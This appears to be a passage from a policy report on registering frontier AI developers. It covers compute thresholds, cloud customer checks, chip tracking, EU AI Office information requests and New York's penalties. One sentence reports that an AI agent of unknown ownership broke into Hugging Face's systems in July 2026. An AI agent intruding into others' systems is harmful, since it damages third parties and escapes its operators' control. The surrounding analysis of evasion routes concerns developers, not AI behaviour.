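A cluster at a third of the US threshold could therefore train a model above New York's threshold in three months. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a threshold of 10^20 would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The formula above gives about 38,000, but both figures are well below the 100,000 chips needed to reach the US threshold.

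Better training methods let more developers train leading models on clusters too small to require registration. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer with 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the threshold, could complete a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in 87 days. To learn about such a developer in advance, a regulator would need a threshold of around 10^19 operations per second. But as chips get cheaper, a threshold that low would cover more companies each year, many of which will never train a leading model.

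### Quarterly reports from cluster owners

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to clusters in a single data centre that had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and were capable of 10^20 operations per second.

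The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes this as a pilot. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system, which it set out in the Federal Register (2024). A US person or company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

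- train any AI model using more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, on machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second

The connection could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Owners had to calculate a cluster's speed without the gains chips get from skipping zeros in the data. But the proposal did not specify a number format, which can decide whether a cluster is covered. A cluster of 60,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic, above it.

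Reports would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company that planned to take over a cluster in September would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because the April report would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up question. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

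The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, and how the company protects them from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company did about them
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The topics all concern models, except for the last part of the fourth. A company that only rented out chips would have had little to report on them. None of the topics covers a cluster's location, which the order expressly required, but BIS could have added that question because the list was only a minimum.

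BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which is a light burden for a company that owns 100,000 advanced chips.

The proposal was weaker on clusters abroad. It covered the foreign branches of American companies, but a subsidiary incorporated in Norway is a separate company under Norwegian law, so the rule might not have covered a cluster it owned there. The rule clearly did not cover a cluster that a French company owned in France.

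An owner could also have stayed below the threshold by dividing its chips between sites. If a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two cities, connected at less than 300 gigabits per second, neither site would reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, although together they would exceed it. In 2024 Heim and colleagues still thought that training a large model required all the chips to be in one place. A threshold for a single cluster becomes less informative as developers get better at training across slower connections.

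The legal basis was also fragile. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Heim and colleagues thought this was not a sufficient basis for continuous reporting and verification. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, and no final rule appears to have followed.

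### Identity checks by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may know about a large training run even if the developer tells nobody. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should have to "know their customers", as banks do. Heim and colleagues developed the idea into a procedure. The cloud company would list the combinations of chips it offers that could train a leading model. Anyone who asked for one would have to prove their identity, disclose who ultimately owned their organisation and declare what they wanted the chips for. The company would then check whether the customer used the chips as declared, and investigate if they did not.

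In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one renting a single server, and to report those who trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, would intrude on privacy and would make American cloud companies less competitive. The proposal did not cover American customers, because the executive order already required American developers to report their own training. Heim and colleagues would have included American customers so that the government could compare a developer's report with the cloud company's records. The department appears not to have issued a final version of the proposal.

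Cloud companies' checks on AI developers work less well when the two are the same business or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, and close partners both profit when a new model comes out early. Heim and colleagues therefore want outside scrutiny of such arrangements and protection for whistleblowers. They would also apply the rules to companies that use their chips only internally.

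A customer can also divide its training among several cloud companies, much as some bank customers split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. If a developer performs 4 × 10^25 operations with each of three companies in turn, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each company sees only a third of it.

Heim and colleagues suggest watching the rate as well as the total. If each part of the training takes 30 days, the customer is using about 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second, enough to pass 10^26 within three months. That would give each cloud company a reason to ask what the customer is doing. But somebody would have to compare the companies' records to prove that the three parts belong to one model.

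### What a cloud company can observe

Cloud companies already collect most of the data they would need, mainly for billing and maintenance. This table is based on the assessment by Heim and colleagues:

| Information | Does the cloud company have it? | What it shows | How a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | False details |
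| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most operations the customer could have performed | Very difficult, except by using several companies |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training | By changing how the work runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some companies collect it | A closer estimate of the operations performed | As above |
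| Code, training data, model design | No | What the model is and what it learned from | Already hidden |

The number of chips a customer rents, and for how many hours, gives only an upper limit on the computation used for training. A customer who rents 100,000 H100s for a year at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is enough to train a dozen models above New York's threshold, but the customer could instead use it all to answer users' questions with an old model.

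A cloud company can distinguish training from running a model by looking at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected training to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet. A public chatbot constantly exchanges data with its users. Researchers used automatic classification to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy in a test on a set of more than 3,000 computing jobs, though conditions were more uniform than they would be in a commercial data centre.

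Even a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would not be accurate enough for automatic reports to a regulator. Suppose a cloud company runs 2,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are training runs above the threshold. If the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it will flag nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 100 other jobs. The company could reasonably question a customer whose job is flagged, but should not treat the flag as proof of a violation.

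Reinforcement learning has probably made training harder to identify since 2024, because a model writing practice answers looks much like a finished model in use. A cloud company might therefore recognise the original training run but miss this later stage.

A cloud company can't check what data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code, which customers won't accept. Newer chips may get around this with "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the work secret but can certify selected facts about it. A developer could then prove that a run used 8 × 10^25 operations without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

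Foreign customers also worry that an American cloud company might have to give their records to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that the company could report these customers to their own governments instead, if those governments agreed to share some of the information with the US government. This might satisfy a customer in Germany, but it would be of little use to the United States if the customer's government were a rival.

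### The customer checks now in force

In November 2026 the United States added a narrower customer check to its export controls. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from evading limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

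The rule is mainly a licensing law, but it requires businesses to find out who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other restricted destinations. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count as well. Suppliers are expected to ask the data centre about its customers and their owners. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, if the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt.

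The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The threshold for Biden's cluster reports was more than 130 times higher. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take over a year to perform even 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a leading model from scratch.

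Dividing chips between sites is also less useful under this rule than under the 2024 proposal. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources, balance work between them or copy data as a single system, and it sets no minimum connection speed.

Suppose a data centre in Norway owns 20,000 H100s, bought from an American supplier in 2025, and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 1,000 chips come to about 16 million units, so the data centre needs a licence even though they are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that a change in how a data centre uses its chips can bring them under the rule. A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such a customer has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence.

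The Norwegian data centre would have nothing to file under the rule if it instead rented all 20,000 chips to a Californian laboratory to train a leading model. The chip supplier might keep a record of the data centre's customer checks, but BIS would see that record only if it asked for it.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States. Exporters must report the exempt shipments to BIS every month, so over time BIS will be able to build a partial register of American-owned chips in those five countries.

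The rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because the chips have not been exported. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is not yet law but would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to chips. Kasanmascheff reports that one expert thinks this could cover the rental of computing power.

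Other governments collect information about data centres for different reasons. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. These reports can help locate large facilities, but they don't show whether the facilities hold AI chips or ordinary web servers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The chip disclosures would make this closer to a true hardware register than the EU's reports are.

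### Tracking individual chips

A register of chips would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner would update the entry after selling or moving the chip. A regulator could use it to check other reports. If the register showed that a company had acquired 120,000 H100s, with a combined speed of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but the company had reported no large cluster, the regulator would know to ask where the chips were and how they were connected.

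The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling, especially to China, so it concerns the location of exported chips. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where many of the leading developers train their models. Manufacturers would have to tell the government when they had credible information that chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

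The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says this could involve site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself. The last option demands the most from manufacturers. A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion could also have caused the delay.

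The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says that staff at Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing. But Nvidia has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could meet requirements that its trade group opposes.

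The inspections described in the bill would be a weak substitute. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the text specifies "periodic" audits, not random ones. Smugglers who know when inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the count or hide the ones they shouldn't have. Rehman is not a lawyer, and the Commerce Department could still order surprise visits, but the quoted text doesn't require it to.

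The bill has a good chance of becoming law soon. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even if it became law that month, chips might not need a tracking mechanism until December 2027. Chips already abroad would apparently stay outside the system until someone re-exported or transferred them.

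### Registration by treaty

A national register doesn't cover activity in other countries, and it gives developers a reason to move there. Heim and colleagues therefore point to the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, as a model. A similar organisation could agree on when cloud companies must identify their customers and help governments share what they learn.

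Belfield's plan borrows from the control of nuclear technology. Each country would require its companies to report large data centres and training runs in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor whether countries enforced these rules. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, every advanced chip would have a unique identity and an entry in a register. Random audits and records of each transfer would be added later. Countries that the agency had not certified would be unable to import the chips.

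Inspectors would also need to detect secret training runs on registered chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return an answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets. But a chip running a model for customers is busy too, so the inspector would still need another way to tell this from training.

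The plan depends on countries needing chips that only the United States and its partners can supply. China is developing its own chips, and a country that can make them domestically could stay out of the agreement and leave them unregistered. Heim and colleagues add that some governments might offer light supervision to attract data centres, as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies.

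Belfield acknowledges that the case for the whole plan would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites or found much more efficient methods. Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the efficiency gains have begun. Inspectors looking for training runs of 10^26 operations could concentrate on clusters of tens of thousands of H100s, but to find a run of 10^25 completed within three months, they would also have to watch clusters with just over 3,000.

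## Finding and penalising those who do not register

New York and the EU have no register of hardware, so they depend largely on developers to come forward. A regulator can't tell from New York's list alone whether any companies are missing, and has to compare it with records from other sources.

### Checking the list against other records

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
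| Public model documentation | A capable model and the company behind it | Leaves out models that stay inside the company |
| Company accounts | Whether group revenue exceeded $500 million | Many private companies publish none |
| Outside compute estimates | Whether a model probably crossed the threshold | Very wide ranges for secretive developers |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented enough chips | No general duty to report large training runs |
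| Whistleblowers | Secret models and false calculations | Somebody has to risk a career |
| Complaints | Names missing from the list | Customers and rivals see only finished products |
| Formal information requests | The company's own figures | The regulator must already know whom to ask |

New York's Act gives DIGIT one way to check for unregistered developers, because every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a frontier model. A company that publishes a report expressly to comply with the Act has admitted that its model is above 10^26 operations, so DIGIT only needs to find out its group's revenue. But the Act also accepts a system card, a technical description that many developers publish for every model, so publishing a card does not by itself amount to that admission.

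DIGIT could then turn to outside estimates. If researchers estimate that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, even half that figure would be above the threshold. If the company's accounts also show revenue of $2 billion, DIGIT has good grounds to ask why it hasn't registered.

An employee is usually the best source of information about a model that never leaves the company. The AI Office now has a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with providers of AI models or systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also has a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models. These firms have a legal right to complain about a model's provider, and often have reason to, because they need the provider's documentation to meet their own duties.

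New York's Act has no whistleblower clause, although the state's general labour law protects employees who report lawbreaking. California's frontier model law requires whistleblower protections, as The Paypers, a payments news site, notes. The New York Act requires DIGIT to let the public report safety incidents, but it doesn't mention reports of unregistered developers. It also doesn't expressly let DIGIT inspect a company or demand its documents. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under other state law and, according to the National Law Review, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

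### The AI Office's first information requests

In the EU, *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it complies. This could include the calculation behind a claim that a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

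The AI Office first used this power in August 2026, but sources disagree about the exact date. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and has dealt with the Office on their behalf, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The later date probably comes from the Commission's publicity. Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

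About ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Mondaq account says "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman used that figure for both areas together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

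The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and computers that hold it. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions also covered what access outside evaluators get, whether developers act on the evaluators' advice, and how developers monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

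The Office titled the document "Simple request for information", but Article 91, which governs models, requires the provider to supply the information, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't. In some areas of EU law a "simple" request is voluntary, and the Mondaq account describes such a rule for certain AI systems, but Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from binding ones.

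The Commission at first withheld the recipients' names. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

Nothing public suggests that the Office asked any company why it had failed to notify a model. But it evidently tracks who has not complied, since it sent the copyright questions to companies chosen partly because they had published no summary. It could do the same for notifications by writing to every known provider whose model outsiders estimate was trained with close to 10^25 FLOP.

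If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission can examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the same access as the provider's employees have, including to the source code and weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Such an evaluation shows what a model can do, but logs and invoices are better evidence of how much computing power went into it.

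### What New York can charge

New York has two sets of penalties. Under section 1428 of the Act, as published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. DIGIT must first give notice and hold a hearing. It can also charge an amount equal to any share of the regulator's costs that the developer owes.

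Separately, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. One ground is failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. It is debatable whether this covers a missing disclosure statement.

A developer would point out that the Act uses "file" for the disclosure statement and "transmit" for the summaries of risk from internal use. It could add that the legislature set a specific penalty for not filing, and that the attorney general's clause closely follows California's law, which has no register. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly.

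The attorney general has the stronger argument. The statement is a document, and a company that files it through a portal transmits it in the ordinary sense. The daily penalty also applies "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act, a phrase that would have little effect for a missing statement if the daily penalty were the only one. The law firm Wiley Rein reads the clause this way in its summary of the Act. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which reproduces the governor's announcement of the law, mentions suits over "failure to submit required reporting", though this could refer only to the safety reports.

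False information is harder to penalise. The attorney general's ground for false statements covers only those about catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework, so it would not cover a false list of owners. The attorney general would instead have to argue that an inaccurate statement is not a "compliant" document.

### Whether it pays to stay hidden

A full year of daily penalties comes to $365,000. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the lowest at which the duty applies, that is 0.073 per cent of revenue. The percentage falls as the company grows:

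| Annual revenue | New York: one year of daily penalties | New York: with the maximum for a first violation | EU: maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 365,000 (0.073%) | 1.365 million (0.27%) | 15 million (3%) |
| 5 billion | 365,000 (0.0073%) | 1.365 million (0.027%) | 150 million (3%) |
| 50 billion | 365,000 (0.00073%) | 1.365 million (0.0027%) | 1.5 billion (3%) |

The New York figures are in dollars and the EU figures in euros. The table assumes that the attorney general's clause covers a missing statement and that a year without one counts as a single violation, which the Act doesn't specify.

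Registrants also pay for the register, so a company that stays hidden saves money. With eight registrants and equal shares, each would pay about $1.3 million a year. Suppose one of them hides for a year. If DIGIT finds it, it pays the $1.3 million anyway, plus $365,000. On average, hiding saves money unless the chance of getting caught is above:

1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 0.365) ≈ 78 per cent

Adding the attorney general's $1 million lowers the figure to 49 per cent. If the state instead divided its costs among companies according to revenue, a company near the $500 million threshold might owe only about $8,000, and a 2 per cent chance of detection would be enough to make hiding more expensive, on average, than registering. How DIGIT divides its costs may therefore affect compliance more than the size of the daily penalty.

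Few companies will decide whether to register on this arithmetic alone. OpenAI could hardly escape New York's notice, and an unregistered developer breaks the law every day that it operates a frontier model there, which would worry its investors, insurers and business customers. The attorney general can also use the state's general business-fraud law to ask a court to stop persistent illegality, and an order to stop serving New York would cost a large developer far more than $1,000 a day. The companies most likely to take the risk are less well known and just above the revenue line, or are honestly unsure of their compute total. It is unclear how DIGIT plans to deal with them. When the state opened the portal, it said it could act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers.

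### Fines in the EU

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies to failing to notify a model, ignoring an information request and giving a misleading answer. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for refused requests, but the Act applies that maximum to misleading national authorities, not to model providers defying the Commission.

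The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider would have a good defence if it had documented a careful estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that turned out to be wrong, but not if it had never made an estimate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

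A provider can't easily avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, but for a continuing breach that period begins only when the breach ends. If a provider should have notified a model in March 2027 and did so in March 2029, the Commission could probably fine it until March 2034. Each information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so filing a form late would not be enough by itself.

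No fine under these powers appears to be public yet. This seems normal, judging by Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Making customers enforce the register

The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues relied less on fines. It would have made it illegal for anyone, including companies and government bodies, to use the services of an unregistered model, which would have given customers a reason to ask developers for proof of registration. For a developer that sells access to its model, losing every law-abiding customer would be a far heavier penalty than $1,000 a day, and the regulator would not have to find the developer first.

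The idea works much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes a model far above the threshold and never registers it in the United States. An American bank considering it would probably check the register, find nothing and choose another model. The cloud companies and download sites that host the unregistered model might also remove it.

If a student already has a copy of the model on a home computer, there is nobody to ask the student for proof of registration, and a regulator is unlikely to notice. The laboratory earns nothing from the download, so losing the student as a user does not hurt it. A small software firm might not know it was breaking the law, because somebody else had fine-tuned and renamed the model. The firm could not register the model either, because it would not know how the laboratory had trained it.

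The ban would therefore mostly burden cautious businesses that pose little danger, and would barely affect a criminal with a copy of the weights. The regulator might also be afraid to penalise a deceptive filing by striking the model off the register, because if the model had 100 million users, the ban would immediately make it illegal for all of them to keep using it.

A narrower, more practical version could apply only to large businesses, public bodies and companies that host models, and protect anyone who relied on the official list in good faith. That list would have to be public and name models, although Hadfield and colleagues wanted the technical details to stay confidential. New York publishes only the names of companies, so a customer there could not use its list to check a particular model.

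### Foreign developers and small offices

New York's Act applies to a foreign laboratory if its model operates even partly in the state, but the state may struggle to collect a penalty from a laboratory with no American office, bank account or paying customers. The laboratory could ignore the hearing, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. The European Commission has more leverage over a foreign company that sells in Europe because it can restrict or withdraw the model there.

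The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In 2026, Agence Europe counted 140 people in the entire office, about 40 of whom worked on safety. A team that size can read 30 replies, but it would struggle to investigate several uncooperative companies at once.

The Office also works under political pressure. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

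### The federal challenge to state laws

New York also faces a federal government that wants to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), a legal commentary, puts the money at about $21 billion and names the RAISE Act among the laws the administration might target.

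Neither the order nor the task force cancels any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that federal rules replaced state ones for airlines and car emissions because Congress passed statutes to replace them, which it has not done for AI. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the constitution, for example by burdening trade between states or compelling speech. A form that asks for a company's address and owners is harder to challenge as compelled speech than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

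The courts have not settled the matter. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this.

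Congress is the more serious threat to the register. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would very probably have covered New York's registration duty, because that duty forbids large companies to develop a frontier model in the state without filing.

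A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Registration does not clearly fall under any of these, so New York might keep its list of companies but lose the safety frameworks and incident reports that make the list useful. However, one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November that state laws more protective than the federal one should remain in force, and Democrats will control the House from January.

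By the end of November 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had displaced New York's law, so large developers must register by 1 January. A company that expects Congress to abolish the duty could decide to wait. If it waited six months and DIGIT then charged it for every day, the daily penalties would total about $181,000.

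## How registration compares with licensing, audits and other tools

The federal bills that could displace New York's register rely mainly on other tools, such as outside audits, incident reports and a power to suspend dangerous work. These tools give a regulator more information or more power than a register does, but most of them take more expertise to run and cost developers more.

| Tool | What the regulator learns | What it can stop | Expertise it needs | Cost to developers | How it fails |
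|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is active and whom to contact | Operating without a filing | Clerical and legal | Low | Some developers never file |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | What companies promise and what has gone wrong | Nothing directly | Enough to judge a report | Low to moderate | Vague promises, unnoticed incidents |
| Independent audits | Whether companies keep their promises | Nothing directly | Enough to supervise auditors | Moderate to high | Auditors depend on their clients |
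| Pre-release testing | What a particular model can do | Nothing, unless the tester can block release | High | Delay, and access for testers | Missed abilities, queues |
| Licensing or approval | Whatever applicants have to prove | Training, release or both | Very high | High | Slow or careless decisions, capture by industry |
| Liability | What comes out in court | Little before the harm happens | Judges and expert witnesses | Low until somebody sues | Harm too large to pay for or too hard to trace |
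| Export controls | Who receives chips or models abroad | Unlicensed transfers | Moderate to high | Lost sales, sometimes overnight | Redesigned products, powers stretched beyond their purpose |

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four of these approaches: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Its co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national register. The paper judges each approach by whether the technology needed to comply exists, whether the government could run the scheme, and whether it would reduce the intended harm without damaging some other goal. All four do badly on at least one of these criteria. The paper also finds that the categories overlap in practice, since a register that requires test results works partly as an audit.

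### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 imposes disclosure and reporting duties on frontier AI developers without a register. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer.

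New York has similar duties, a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and a register. Illinois has all three. According to National Law Review, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. The statement's contents and the $1,000 daily penalty closely match New York's. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, so for most of 2027 Illinois will know who the large developers are but have little to check them against.

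California probably loses little by having no register, because most of the companies it regulates are well known and have their headquarters there. A register is more useful to a state that regulates companies based elsewhere.

Companies write their own frameworks, a weakness that a register can't fix. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its published commitments, which gives the developer a reason to commit to less. For example, it could replace a promise to test whether every model can help with biological weapons with a promise to "consider appropriate testing", which it could hardly break.

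Incident reports are harder to weaken, and Guha and colleagues put them first among their recommendations. They require little technical capacity, they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to ask about, and aviation and drug regulators have run similar systems for years. But a company can report only what it notices. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A regulator with a current list of contacts could have asked every large developer on the first day whether the agent was theirs.

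### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent expert every year to audit whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends both to the state within 30 days of receiving the audit, so the state gets an expert opinion without having to employ the experts itself.

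Guha and colleagues collected evidence from other industries on when to trust the judgements of inspectors and auditors. In one study, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. In randomised trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds instead of by the company they were auditing. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. But it appears to have tightly limited what the auditor examined, and outsiders had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the result.

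Illinois bars auditors with financial conflicts of interest, but developers still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want to be rehired the next year a reason to be lenient.

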